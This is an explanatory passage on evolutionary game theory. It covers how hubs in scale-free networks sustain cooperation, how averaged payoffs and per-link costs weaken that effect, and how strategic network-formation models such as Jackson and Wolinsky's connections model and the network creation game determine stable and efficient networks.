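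Unequal degrees don't always help cooperation, either. *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (2017) used artificial networks and two measured ones, of Internet connections and scientific co-authors. Under some conditions, groups of cooperators who were close together in a space underlying the network sustained cooperation better than hubs did. Making degrees more unequal then hindered cooperation.

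### Accumulated and average payoffs

The hub mechanism depends on players comparing total payoffs. In the textbook chapter *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) replicated the main result and then changed one assumption at a time. Their baseline has 10,000 players, half of whom start as cooperators, on a preferential attachment graph with an average degree of about 4. The payoffs are R = 1, P = 0, T = 1.1875 and S = −0.1875. This is a donation game in which a cooperator loses 0.1875 to give a neighbour 1.1875. Nearly everyone cooperates after a few thousand rounds. On small-world graphs with the same average degree, where most players have close to the average number of links, defection prevails.

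With average payoffs on the preferential attachment graph, cooperation quickly drops to a very low level. If each player instead earns its payoff from one randomly chosen neighbour per round, everyone defects after a few rounds. The chapter quotes Santos and Pacheco, who warned in 2006 that dividing payoffs by the number of interactions affects the results.

Averaging payoffs instead of accumulating them removes a cooperating hub's protection from defectors who exploit it. With accumulated payoffs and b = 1.5 in the one-parameter game, a cooperating hub with 200 cooperating neighbours earns 200, and a defector with two links earns at most 3. With average payoffs, the hub earns 1 and the defector can earn 1.5, so the hub may copy a defector that exploits it. In the equations of Poncela and colleagues, dividing by the degree k leaves l for cooperators and bl for defectors, so defectors earn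 more at every degree.

On graphs where everyone has the same degree, the choice between total and average payoffs matters much less. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, point out that averaging divides all payoffs on such graphs by the same number. This changes how strongly players respond to a difference in payoff, but not which player has the higher payoff. Researchers who worked on lattices could therefore use either measure without worrying much.

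Szolnoki and colleagues also tried mixtures of the two, giving accumulated payoffs a weight α and average payoffs a weight 1 − α. Cooperation declined steadily as α fell. At α = 0, cooperators almost died out for b above 1.2, much as they do on regular graphs. But the hubs mostly went on cooperating until α was almost zero. Even a small α can give a hub a large advantage. At α = 0.05, for example, the hub with 200 cooperating neighbours scores 0.05 × 200 + 0.95 × 1, or about 11, while the defector with two links scores less than 1.6.

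At very low α, hubs switched between cooperation and defection too often to spread cooperation for long. Strategies still spread mainly from players with many links to players with few whenever α was above zero. The direction reversed only at α = 0, when payoffs were fully averaged.

Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, started with 5,000 defectors on randomised scale-free graphs and let cooperators appear by mutation. As the average degree rose from 4 to 16, cooperation fell when payoffs were accumulated and rose when they were averaged, so the gap between the two narrowed. The average degree made less difference when they started with half the players cooperating, as Santos and Pacheco did. But Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, concluded that unequal degrees alone cannot sustain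 cooperation when the average degree is high.

The appropriate measure depends on what a link represents. Accumulated payoffs make sense if a player can deal with 200 partners as easily as with two. Average payoffs make more sense if everyone has the same amount of time to divide among their partners. The hubs in the 2005 simulations succeeded because they could play an unlimited number of games, and deducting some payoff for each game also weakens them.

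### Noise, harsher payoffs and rare cooperators

Izquierdo and colleagues' other changes are small, and they made each one separately. They illustrate each with a representative run, so their figures are less precise than those of Santos and Pacheco.

| Change to the baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | Nearly everyone cooperates |
| 1% chance of choosing a strategy at random when revising | About half cooperate |
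| T = 1.375 and S = −0.375 | Everyone defects within a few hundred rounds |
| 20% cooperators at the start | Very little cooperation |
| 10% cooperators at the start | Usually no cooperation |

With two strategies, one per cent noise makes each player switch by accident about once every 200 rounds. When a cooperating hub switches to defection, it collects the temptation payoff from all its cooperating neighbours, and they start to copy it. Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci (2007), in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, found that with accumulated payoffs cooperation generally recovered from mutations, but failed to recover in a sizable number of runs when the mutations targeted hubs.

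The harsher payoffs still describe a fairly generous donation game. The benefit to the neighbour is about 6.3 times the cost to the cooperator in the baseline, and still about 3.7 times the cost in the run where everyone defects. Ichinose and Sayama varied the payoffs in the same way and found that cooperation survived only near a benefit of 1.1, which is 11 times the cost. Their conditions were harder, since there were no cooperators at first and mutations continued throughout. Even so, the high cooperation found in 2005 at values of b well above 1.5 depends heavily on S = 0, because a cooperating hub could be surrounded by defectors at the start without losing anything.

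*From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* (Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos, 2012) reports that unequal degrees change the problem the population faces as a whole. Graphs with equal degrees tend to let cooperators and defectors coexist, whereas unequal degrees favour whichever strategy is already common enough. When degrees are unequal, a population that starts with few cooperators can therefore lose them all, even if the same payoffs would have led to near-universal cooperation had half the population cooperated at the start.

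Rare cooperators do not always die out, though. In the one-parameter game with b = 1.2 and an average degree of 8, Ichinose and Sayama saw cooperation spread from occasional mutants within the first 300 to 400 generations. Mutation kept producing new cooperators until some happened to form a group. Without mutation, no cooperators can appear once the first ones are gone. Exploited cooperators also lost nothing, unlike those in the textbook's runs.

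### How unequal the degrees need to be

*Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks* (2007) reports that cooperation changes gradually as researchers gradually vary the graph between one whose nodes have similar degrees and one grown by preferential attachment. Still larger hubs may not help cooperation further, because they also make the outcome depend on fewer nodes.

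Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017), in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes*, grew graphs of 1,000 players in which newcomers preferred to link to older players. A parameter α (unrelated to the payoff weight above) set the strength of this preference. Players compared accumulated payoffs using the Fermi rule. The payoffs were R = 1, P = 0, T = λ and S = 1 − λ, which define a donation game with cost λ − 1. Each result is an average over 10,000 runs.

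With fairly noisy copying, the range of λ over which cooperators were certain to take over was widest for α between 0.6 and 0.9. Larger hubs allowed cooperators to win in harsher games, but only in some runs. In those games the outcome closely followed the hubs' initial strategies, so an average of 50 per cent cooperation could mean that half the runs ended with everyone cooperating and half with everyone defecting.

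The best "intermediate" range of α corresponds to γ between about 2.1 and 2.7, where γ = (1 + α)/α is the exponent of the degree distribution in a large network. Ordinary preferential attachment has γ = 3, or α = 0.5, which is slightly less unequal than the optimum. Pinheiro and Hartmann's result is therefore no argument against hubs of the usual size, but it suggests that a researcher who reports only average cooperation may overlook how much depends on a few players.

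*NetworkGames* (2025), a small study with language models as players, found a similar dependence. It placed 50 models on preferential attachment graphs and assigned each a personality type. Giving the five best-connected players a sociable, considerate type produced 67.5 per cent cooperation, compared with 43.8 per cent in the baseline. A commanding type in the same positions reduced it to 28 per cent. Because the hubs' personalities were assigned, the study shows the influence of their position but does not test whether they would come to cooperate by copying successful players.

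Simulations also suggest that how hubs revise their strategies matters as much as how many links they have. *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks* (2026) has players contribute to common pots, which are multiplied by a factor r and shared out. On scale-free graphs, cooperation survived when r was at least 3. A hub that copies others based only on payoff is unlikely to imitate a neighbour with few links, because such a neighbour rarely earns as much. If players also tend to conform to their neighbours, hubs are not protected from such imitation in the same way, and the study reports that conformity had no simple effect on cooperation.

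*Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (2026) starts from the observation that unequal networks can suppress cooperation as well as support it. In most earlier models, players could have different numbers of links, but they all revised their strategies in the same way. In the 2026 model, players can also differ in how much they learn about others and how much weight they give to their own information. Cooperation increased significantly when hubs had access to more social information but also relied more on their own information. The study checked this result on collaboration networks from the software platform GitHub.

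## What a cost per link does to the simulation results

The hubs in these simulations may play hundreds of games per round, and they pay nothing to keep their partners. Suppose instead that every player pays a link cost of h per round for each of its links, whatever strategy it plays. In the one-parameter Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs become:

| Payoff to the row player | Other cooperates | Other defects |
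|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 − h | −h |
| Defect | T − h | −h |

A cost per link, h, does not change how much a player gains by defecting, so the dilemma stays the same. On a graph where every player has the same degree, the level of cooperation does not change either. On a scale-free graph, however, a fairly small h can remove most of the advantage that hubs give to cooperation.

### Why the same deduction affects players differently

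A player with k links pays kh per round. When player x compares itself with player y, the gap between their accumulated payoffs therefore changes from Py − Px to

Py − Px − h(ky − kx).

If the two players have the same degree, the last term is zero, so the cost cancels. The denominator of the proportional copying rule also stays the same, because h lowers the best and worst payoffs of a single game equally. But if y has more links than x, the cost makes x less likely to copy y.

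Suppose that a share p of every player's neighbours cooperates. A cooperator with k links then earns k(p − h) and a defector earns k(Tp − h). With p = 0.4 and T = 1.2, a hub with 50 links and a player with two links earn the following:

| Player | h = 0 | h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hub, cooperates | 20 | −5 |
| Hub, defects | 24 | −1 |
| Two links, cooperates | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Two links, defects | 0.96 | −0.04 |

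Without a cost, players with two links will copy a hub whether it cooperates or defects. At h = 0.5, a hub earns less than a player with two links, and the cooperating hub earns least of all. Extra links lower a cooperator's payoff once h exceeds p, but they keep raising a defector's until h reaches Tp. With T = 1.5, for example, the defecting hub would earn 5 at h = 0.5, while the cooperating hub would still lose 5.

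A cooperating hub does much better once it has converted its neighbours. With 50 cooperating neighbours, it earns 25 even at h = 0.5. Reaching that point is difficult from a random start, when only about half of its neighbours cooperate. *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks* reports that cooperation regularly falls at the beginning of a run even without a link cost, and a cost makes this early period more dangerous for cooperating hubs.

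The cost matters only if payoffs have a substantial influence on copying. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, give a general condition for the case where this influence is very weak. Cooperators are then more common than defectors in the long run if

σR + S > T + σP,

where σ depends on the graph and the update rule but not on the payoffs. Subtracting h from all four payoffs lowers both sides by (σ + 1)h, so the cost makes no difference. But hubs may not help cooperation in this case anyway. For a star, under an update rule in which neighbours compete to replace a randomly chosen player, σ equals 1. The condition then fails in every Prisoner's Dilemma, because T is greater than R and P is greater than S.

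### Three ranges of cost

*Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* (Masuda, 2007) reports simulations of the game with link costs on graphs of 5,000 players with an average degree of 8. Some were scale-free graphs grown by preferential attachment, and the others were random graphs in which every player had eight neighbours. Half the players cooperated at the start, and all players compared accumulated payoffs using the proportional rule. Masuda averaged the share of cooperators over the last 200 of 5,000 generations and over 25 runs.

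The cost per link, h, had no effect on the graphs with equal degrees. On the scale-free graphs, the results fell into three ranges of h, with boundaries near 0.24 and 2. Below 0.24, scale-free graphs supported cooperation much as they do when h is zero. Hubs settled on cooperation early, and players with few links kept changing strategy to follow them.

When the cost per link, h, was between 0.24 and 2, players with more links earned less, and hubs changed strategy more often than other players. At h = 0.3, scale-free graphs still had more cooperators than the equal-degree graphs, but only for temptations (T) up to about 1.4. At h = 0.6 this advantage ended at about T = 1.1, and at h = 1 there was no advantage. The results were similar for a donation game, in which a cooperator also loses something to each defecting neighbour.

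Above h = 2, scale-free graphs again seemed to do better. About half of the players cooperated after 5,000 generations, whatever the temptation. But half had also cooperated at the start, and Masuda found that players with few links could keep their initial strategies for more than 300,000 generations. The apparent advantage was therefore temporary, and the share of cooperators would eventually have fallen.

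The copying rule explains why the change is so slow. Suppose h = 2, T = 1.5 and half of everyone's neighbours cooperate. A cooperator with four links, the fewest possible on these graphs, earns 4 × (0.5 − 2) = −6. A defector with five links earns 5 × (0.75 − 2) = −6.25. The cooperator has no reason to copy this defector, because the cost of the extra link outweighs what the defector gains by exploiting others. Players with few links therefore rarely find a neighbour worth copying, while hubs copy them. Having few links protects defectors in the same way. At h = 2, Masuda found that defectors survived for a long time even in games where cooperation is always the better choice.

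In the snowdrift game, the equal-degree graphs again gave the same result at every h. Scale-free graphs had more cooperators only when h was close to zero or negative (a negative h rewards players for taking part), and the advantage disappeared at around h = 1. The loss of cooperation was smaller than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the costs in the two games are not directly comparable, because the snowdrift payoffs in this study rise as the cost-to-benefit ratio of cooperation falls. When the ratio is 0.1, mutual cooperation gives each player 5, and h = 1 removes a fifth of that. When the ratio is 0.5, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and the same h removes all of it.

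Masuda also tried scale-free graphs from the configuration model and ordinary random graphs, whose degrees vary less. Neither increased cooperation at higher costs. So replacing the grown graph with a random one that has the same degrees does not avoid the problem.

### The choice of zero

Many researchers fix R = 1 and P = 0 and vary only T and S. This loses no generality in a well-mixed population under the many update rules for which adding the same number to every payoff leaves the outcome unchanged. But when payoffs are accumulated and nodes have different degrees, adding a constant can change the outcome. Masuda therefore counts three free parameters, T, S and the cost per link h, instead of the two in earlier studies. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts mapped cooperation over a wide range of T and S, but only for h = 0.

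*Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks* had already shown the problem by shifting all the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma on scale-free graphs by a constant. Subtracting 1, equivalent to setting h = 1, reduced cooperation. Adding 5 made the results unpredictable, with high cooperation in some runs and widespread defection in others.

A gift for every link also endangers cooperation. Without the gift, a hub with 200 defecting neighbours earns nothing by defecting, so it will readily copy a cooperating hub. With 5 added to every payoff, it earns 1,000, while a cooperating hub with 150 cooperating neighbours earns only 900, so the larger hub goes on defecting. The usual explanation of cooperation on scale-free graphs therefore depends on a defecting hub earning little once its neighbours defect, which happens only if mutual defection yields little or nothing.

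*Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci, 2009) found similar problems in the snowdrift game, with 4,900 players and an average degree of 4. With 1 subtracted from all payoffs, scale-free graphs had less cooperation than square lattices. With 1 added, scale-free graphs had no more cooperation than random graphs, and the results varied greatly from run to run.

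They proposed subtracting from each payoff the amount that a player can guarantee itself in a single game, which is P in the Prisoner's Dilemma and S in the snowdrift game. Any constant added to all the payoffs then cancels. Unequal degrees still increased cooperation under this scheme, though in the Prisoner's Dilemma by less than with ordinary accumulated payoffs. The scheme makes sense if the zero point is arbitrary, but on a network zero is what a player gets from a link it does not have. The scheme cannot represent a link cost, because a player who defects in the game with a cost is sure of getting at least −h. Subtracting that amount adds h back to every payoff and restores the game with free links.

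Dividing payoffs by degree does not fully represent the cost either, because it only removes the hub's advantage, whereas a cost per link can put the hub at a disadvantage. *Conformity enhances network reciprocity in evolutionary social dilemmas* (2014) notes that researchers proposed this division partly because a player might be unable to maintain many links for free.

In the baseline run of the textbook replication by Izquierdo and colleagues, mutual cooperation gave each player a payoff of 1, and nearly everyone cooperated. *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules* then subtracts a small cost per link, 0.25, from every payoff and leaves everything else unchanged. Cooperation drops significantly, even though two cooperators still get 0.75 each from their link. This single run agrees with Masuda's results on a different game.

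### An abrupt fall

Cooperation declined continuously when Szolnoki and colleagues moved step by step from accumulated to average payoffs, but a rising link cost can reduce it more suddenly. Miękisz, Mohamadichamgavi and Łącki (2024), in *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on scale-free networks*, extended simulations from a 2005 bachelor thesis by Bartosz Sułkowski, who had studied link costs independently of Masuda. They simulated 10,000 players who copied the neighbour with the highest payoff, except for a one in a thousand chance of doing the opposite. With T = 1.5 and an average degree of 12, almost everyone cooperated at h = 0.4, while cooperators and defectors coexisted at h = 0.48. At h = 0.46 the population switched back and forth between the two states. Ordinary random graphs showed no such jump, and at higher costs they had more cooperation than the scale-free ones.

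A rough calculation by Miękisz and colleagues shows where the critical cost might come from. It assumes a lone defector in a population of cooperators, with T = 1.5 and an average degree of 8. A defector with eight links earns 8 × (1.5 − h) = 12 − 8h. Its neighbours have about 18.4 links on average, because following a link tends to lead to well-connected players. Each neighbour gets 1 from everyone except the defector and loses h on every link, so it earns 17.4 − 18.4h. When links are free, the cooperator earns 17.4 and the defector 12. But the cooperator has more than twice as many links, so its payoff falls faster as h rises, and the two payoffs become equal at h ≈ 0.52. For T = 1.9 the critical cost is only 0.21. Miękisz and colleagues report good agreement with their simulations.

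The calculation is unreliable for much larger populations, though. The average degree of a neighbour grows with the size of a scale-free network, so the formula gives a critical cost of about 0.75 for a million players. In simulations with an average degree of 4, *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* (2025) found instead that the critical cost levels off as the population grows.

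That study used the Fermi rule with very little noise and found a critical cost of 0.58 for T = 1.1. This is close to Masuda's finding that at h = 0.6 the advantage of scale-free graphs ends near T = 1.1, although the copying rules and average degrees differ. The study also calculated the outcome from two equations, one for the share of cooperators and one for the share of links that join two cooperators. In this approximation, everyone cooperates at h = 0.5901 and almost everyone defects at h = 0.5902. The change is less extreme in the simulations, where some cooperators survive above the critical cost.

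Near the critical cost, a single hub that switches by accident can move the whole population from one state to the other. Larger populations do this over a narrower range of costs, but within that range they stay in each state no longer than smaller populations do. Averages over time can therefore be as misleading as the averages over runs in Pinheiro and Hartmann's simulations.

### How many partners a hub can serve

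Links also take up time. Maciejewski and colleagues point out that a hub may be unable to play all its neighbours before it, or one of them, next reconsiders its strategy. In one of their models, a randomly chosen player either plays a single game with a random neighbour or reconsiders its strategy. How much unequal degrees helped cooperation depended on the relative frequency of these two events.

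Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and Moreno (2011), in *Cooperation in scale-free networks with limited associative capacities*, instead let each player choose at most k* partners per round. They used preferential attachment graphs with 4,000 players and an average degree of 4. In the one-parameter Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation rose with k* but stopped rising well before k* reached the largest degree in the graph. In the donation game, when the cost of cooperating was high relative to the benefit, cooperation was highest with no limit. When the relative cost was lower, a moderate limit led to more cooperation than no limit, because cooperating hubs helped fewer defectors. Very tight limits always reduced cooperation.

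These results don't show whether hubs could support cooperation if they had time for only a few partners, because k* limits only the partners a player chooses. The player must also play with everyone who chooses it. Most neighbours of a hub have so few links that they choose all their partners, including the hub. By the paper's formula, a hub with 200 links and a limit of 20 still plays about 20 + 180 × 0.95 = 191 games per round. The limit mostly removes games between hubs. The cost in the study's donation game is also not a link cost, because only cooperators pay it.

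### How large the cost is likely to be

None of these simulations estimates h from data, but mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1, so at h = 0.24 keeping a partner costs about a quarter of what a cooperative partner provides. That does not seem too high for a friendship or business relationship that takes regular time and attention, but it would be far too high for a citation or a link between web pages, which takes almost no effort to keep. The range of h in which scale-free graphs help cooperation is therefore more plausible for the networks that first inspired preferential attachment than for many relationships in which people cooperate.

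The estimate also depends on how long a round lasts and when players pay. If a link costs 10 to form and then lasts 100 rounds at no further cost, it costs an average of 0.1 per round.

The cost also doesn't have to rise in proportion to degree. Someone who rents a market stall pays the same rent for ten customers as for a hundred. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* makes a related comparison for the cost of cooperating, in which cooperators did much better on scale-free graphs when each had one fixed cost, spread over all its neighbours, than when it had a new cost in every game. For someone with little time left, though, each further link may have a higher cost than the last.

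Luthi and colleagues defend accumulated payoffs partly by arguing that people with many connections must have managed to establish and maintain them, perhaps through better social skills or more opportunities. If so, each link may cost a hub less than it costs other players. That would weaken Masuda's result, but a researcher who relies on this difference should include it in the model, since giving every player free links is a much stronger assumption.

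### Links that players would rather cut

When h is above 1, even two cooperators lose by being linked, and when it is above T, nobody gains from any link. Masuda suggests that such high costs may still be relevant to environmental problems, political conflicts and human relationships, in which people often have to take part and the best available result is the least bad one. If people are free to leave, it is hard to see why the network would last. Masuda acknowledges that the simulations use static networks, even though at the highest costs everyone would have to cut their links and live as loners.

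The problem begins at much lower costs. For any h above zero, a cooperator loses h on each link to a defector, and two linked defectors each lose h. Half of the players defect at the start of a typical simulation, so on average about three quarters of the links make at least one of the two players worse off. The hubs would lose many of their neighbours before anyone had time to copy them. *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks* similarly objects that the zero-cost simulations work as if someone had "injected" the population into a fully grown network that happened to suit cooperation.

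A cost need not harm cooperation when players can choose their groups or links. *Evolution of cooperation in costly institutions exhibits Red Queen and Black Queen* studies groups that contribute to a common pot, where players can join either a free institution or one that charges for entry. Defectors mostly joined the free one, and cooperators could earn more in the costly one despite the fee. Yoshino and Masuda (2010), in *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma*, let players change their links and found that cooperation evolved even when payoffs were divided by degree. On static networks, cooperation does not evolve under that division.

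Letting players choose their links does not by itself explain a scale-free graph. Suppose that everyone already cooperates and the cost per link, h, is below 1. Each link then earns both players 1 − h, so players would keep adding links until everyone was linked to everyone else. If h is above 1, they would cut every link. In both cases, all players end up with the same number of links. Explaining unequal degrees requires a further assumption, such as costs that differ between players or benefits that reach them through their neighbours' links, as in the connections model that Jackson and Wolinsky published in 1996.

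## Network formation when players choose and pay for links

In *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, Jackson and Wolinsky (1996) let players benefit from their partners and their partners' partners. Self-interested players can then form a star rather than linking to everybody or to nobody. Whether they do depends on the cost of a link and on rules such as who pays for it and who has to agree to it.

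### The connections model

In Jackson and Wolinsky's connections model, people get information or favours from those they know, and smaller benefits from those they can reach through others. A player gets δ from each direct partner, δ² from each partner's partner, δ³ from anyone three links away, and so on, where δ is between 0 and 1. Only the shortest path between two players counts. Each player also pays c for every link it has, so both sides pay for a link. (This c is a link cost, like h in the simulations, and not the cost of cooperating.) Player i therefore earns

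Σj δ^d(i,j) − c·ki,

where the sum covers all the players that i can reach, d(i,j) is the number of links on the shortest path from i to j, and ki is i's degree. Nobody cooperates or defects in this network formation game, because the only moves are making and cutting links.

A network is pairwise stable if no player gains by cutting one of its links and no two unlinked players would both accept a new link, with at least one of them gaining. One player can end a link, but it takes two to make one. A network is efficient if no other network gives the players a higher total payoff. For N players, the results are:

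| Cost per link | Efficient network | Pairwise stable networks |
|---|---|---|
| Below δ − δ² | Complete | Only the complete network |
| From δ − δ² to δ | Star | The star, and often others |
| From δ to δ + (N − 2)δ²/2 | Star | The empty network, sometimes others, but not the star |
| Above δ + (N − 2)δ²/2 | Empty | The empty network is stable |

Two players without a link get at most δ² from each other. A link raises this to δ and costs each of them c, so they will always add it if c is below δ − δ². At higher costs, a link between two players who already share a partner is no longer worth adding. Connecting N players takes at least N − 1 links, and the star is the only network with that many links that keeps all players within two links of each other. The star therefore gives the highest total payoff, unless c is so high that its total is negative.

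With five players and δ = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.875. The payoffs at three different costs are:

| Cost per link | Complete: each player | Star: centre | Star: each leaf | Complete: total | Star: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.65 | −2 | 2.2 |

At c = 0.2, two leaves of a star (players whose only link is to the centre) would each gain 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 by linking to each other. Players keep adding links until the network is complete.

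At c = 0.4, the same two leaves would each lose 0.15 by linking to each other. The centre gains 0.1 from each of its links, and a leaf that cut its only link would lose 0.85, so the star is stable. But the centre earns less than half as much as a leaf, because it pays for four links while each leaf pays for one. Hubs earned low payoffs in Masuda's simulations for the same reason.

At c = 0.6, the centre loses 0.1 on every link and cuts them all. The five players together would have earned 2.2 in the star and now earn nothing. The empty network is the only stable one in this example. The conflict between efficiency and stability grows with the population. With 10,000 players and δ = 0.5, the star is efficient up to a cost of about 1,250 per link, but the centre starts cutting links once the cost exceeds 0.5.

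More generally, when c is above δ, nobody keeps a link to a partner who brings no further connections, so every player in the network must have at least two links. Five players in a ring can satisfy this condition at c = 0.55, where each earns 0.4. Jackson and Wolinsky also give an example with 16 players, δ = 0.9 and c = 1. Four players sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and two more sit along each of its six edges. This network is stable, although its 18 links produce a total payoff of about 140 and a star would produce about 167 with 15 links. The corner players have three links and the others have two, so a high link cost has led to nearly equal degrees.

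### Several stable networks, or none

At c = 0.4, both the star and a ring are stable for our five players, and everyone in the ring earns 0.7. Who meets first can affect whether the star or the ring forms. *A Survey of Models of Network Formation* (Jackson, 2003) describes a process due to Alison Watts that starts from an empty network. At each step, a random pair of players meets, and they add or cut the link between them if this immediately makes them better off.

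If player 1 meets players 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn, they form a star, because player 1 gains 0.1 from each new link and the others gain more. If instead 1 meets 2, 3 meets 4, 2 meets 3, 4 meets 5, and finally 5 meets 1, they form a ring, because each link again benefits both players when they make it. Players with identical interests and costs can thus end up with very unequal degrees or with equal ones.

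At c = 0.6 this process never leaves the empty network, because a single link lowers both players' payoffs. The same happens in larger populations, even when some nonempty network would be stable. Jackson describes a remedy in which players occasionally add or cut a link by mistake, and the modeller finds which networks the process then visits most often in the long run.

With other payoffs there may be no stable network. In one of Jackson's examples, four players gain from trading with one another. If players 1 and 2 form one pair and players 3 and 4 another, each earns 7. Players 2 and 3 then link, which raises each of their payoffs to 8. Player 3 then drops player 4 and earns 11, but this leaves player 2 with 6. Player 2 cuts the link to player 3 and returns to 7. Players 3 and 4 now have no partners, so they link again and the cycle restarts. A simulation that froze this network at any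 point would hold the players to links that some of them wanted to change.

### Who pays and who has to agree

In *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation*, Bala and Goyal (2000) assume that the player who starts a link pays for it alone and does not need the other player's consent. The natural test of stability is then a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its own choices while the others keep theirs. They found that their process quickly led to simple networks such as stars, wheels and generalisations of them.

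The wheel appears when benefits flow only to the player who made the link, as when somebody reads another person's web page. If distance does not reduce the benefit, each player in a wheel makes one link and gets information from everybody else. Nobody could get this information with fewer links, and all players have the same degree.

When benefits flow both ways, the new rule can make an unstable star stable. If the leaves in the earlier five-player example with δ = 0.5 initiate all the links and pay 0.6 for each, a leaf still earns 0.65. The centre, which now pays nothing, earns 2, the most of any player, and has no reason to cut a link. The star survives because the centre no longer pays, not because the total cost of a link has fallen from 1.2 to 0.6. Even if each leaf paid the full 1.2, it would keep 0.05, and cutting the link would leave it with nothing.

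Who pays for a link matters in the simulations with link costs, because a newcomer under preferential attachment always initiates its m links. If initiators paid, each player except the founders would pay for m links, however many it later received. These players would all pay the same total, so the cost would cancel whenever two of them compared accumulated payoffs. Masuda's result therefore depends on charging both ends of a link. This is reasonable if a link is a relationship that takes up both people's time, but not if it is a citation, which takes effort only from the author who makes it.

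Jackson similarly distinguishes citations, which an author can make without permission, from friendships and business partnerships, which usually require both sides to agree. *From bilateral two-way to unilateral one-way flow link-formation* (Olaizola and Valenciano, 2016) connects the two kinds of model, with a version of Jackson and Wolinsky's model at one extreme and a version of Bala and Goyal's at the other.

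If links require consent, Nash equilibrium is too weak a test of stability. Suppose all players simultaneously name the partners they want, and a link forms when two players name each other. If nobody names anyone, no player can gain by naming somebody, because that person has not named them. The empty network is therefore always an equilibrium, even if every link would benefit both sides. Pairwise stability avoids this by letting two players agree to form a link.

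### A price per link and a penalty for distance

Computer scientists have mostly studied a network creation game that Fabrikant and colleagues proposed in 2003 as a model of how the Internet formed. The initiator of a link pays α, and anyone can then use the link for free. Each player wants to minimise

α · (links it pays for) + (sum of its distances to all other players).

Graham, Hamilton and colleagues set out the basic results in *Anarchy is Free in Network Creation*. A new link brings its two ends at least one step closer, which saves each of them at least 1. If α, the cost of a link, is below 1, the initiator gains by adding any missing link, so the complete network forms. If α is between 1 and 2, the complete network still has the lowest total cost, because an extra link saves the two players 2 between them. But an initiator who already shares a partner with the other player saves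 only 1, so a star can be an equilibrium. If α is above 2, the star also has the lowest total cost.

With five players and α = 1.5, the complete network costs 15 for its ten links plus 20 for distances, or 35 in total. The star costs 6 for its four links plus 32 for distances, or 38. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the worst equilibrium's cost to the lowest possible cost. For α between 1 and 2, it approaches 4/(2 + α) in large networks, which is about 1.14 at α = 1.5.

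In this game, the star is an equilibrium at every α of 1 or more, even if its centre pays for all the links, because the distance to an unreachable player counts as infinite and the centre therefore never gains by dropping a leaf. In the connections model, an unreachable player is worth nothing. Infinite losses may be a fair approximation for an Internet provider that must reach every address, but few people would keep a friend however much effort it took. A researcher who used this game to justify hubs in a social network would rule out by assumption the main reason a hub would drop its links, which is that they cost more than they are worth.

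Fabrikant and colleagues conjectured that above some fixed link price, all equilibria except certain transient ones are trees (connected networks without cycles). *On Nash equilibria for a network creation game* disproved this by constructing arbitrarily large equilibria with cycles. Even so, players' self-interest usually adds little to the group's total cost. Graham and colleagues proved that if the link price α is above 2 and not a whole number, the price of anarchy tends to 1 as the network grows.

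Whole-number values of α are an exception because players can then be exactly indifferent about a link. In one equilibrium, a group of players are all linked to one another, and each also pays for links to α − 1 leaves of its own. Degrees in this network are very unequal but take only two values. With α = 4, a network of 10,000 players has 2,500 players with 2,502 links each and 7,500 with one link. Adding a link to another well-connected player would cost a leaf 4 and bring it one step closer to four players, so the leaf would just break even.

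### Changing several links at once

Pairwise stability covers changes to only one link at a time. Jackson warns that a player might lose by cutting any single link but gain by cutting several, so he suggests treating pairwise stability as necessary but not sufficient for a network to last.

Jackson and Wolinsky's co-author model shows how much this can matter. Links have no direct cost in this model, but researchers divide their time equally among their projects, so each new co-author leaves less time for the others. A researcher i with ni co-authors earns

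1 + (1 + 1/ni) · Σj 1/nj,

where the sum covers i's co-authors. Four researchers working in two separate pairs earn 3 each, which is the best they can do as a group. But if two researchers from different pairs start a project together, each of them earns 1 + 1.5 × (1 + 0.5) = 3.25. Their old co-authors lose out and have reasons to look for new projects too. The only pairwise stable network is the complete one, where everyone earns about 2.33.

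No researcher in this network can gain by dropping a single project. But if two of them could drop all their projects except the one they share, each would return to a payoff of 3 and would again have an incentive to take on another co-author. Jackson and Wolinsky show that no network is stable in this model if pairs can cut any number of links at once. The complete network therefore lasts only if the rules prevent pairs from cutting several links at once, even when both would gain.

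A network is what Jackson calls strongly stable if no group of players, of any size, can rearrange its links so that some members gain and none loses. Members may cut any of their links but can add links only among themselves. Jackson thinks this condition suits a few firms in a market better than friendships in a large society. It is so demanding that in many models no network satisfies it.

### Paying the centre

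At c = 0.6, the leaves of the five-player star could keep their centre by paying it. The centre loses 0.1 on each link and a leaf earns 0.65, so any payment between 0.1 and 0.65 per link would leave both better off than without the link. Side payments can therefore hold a star together, but they may also give the leaves a reason to break it up.

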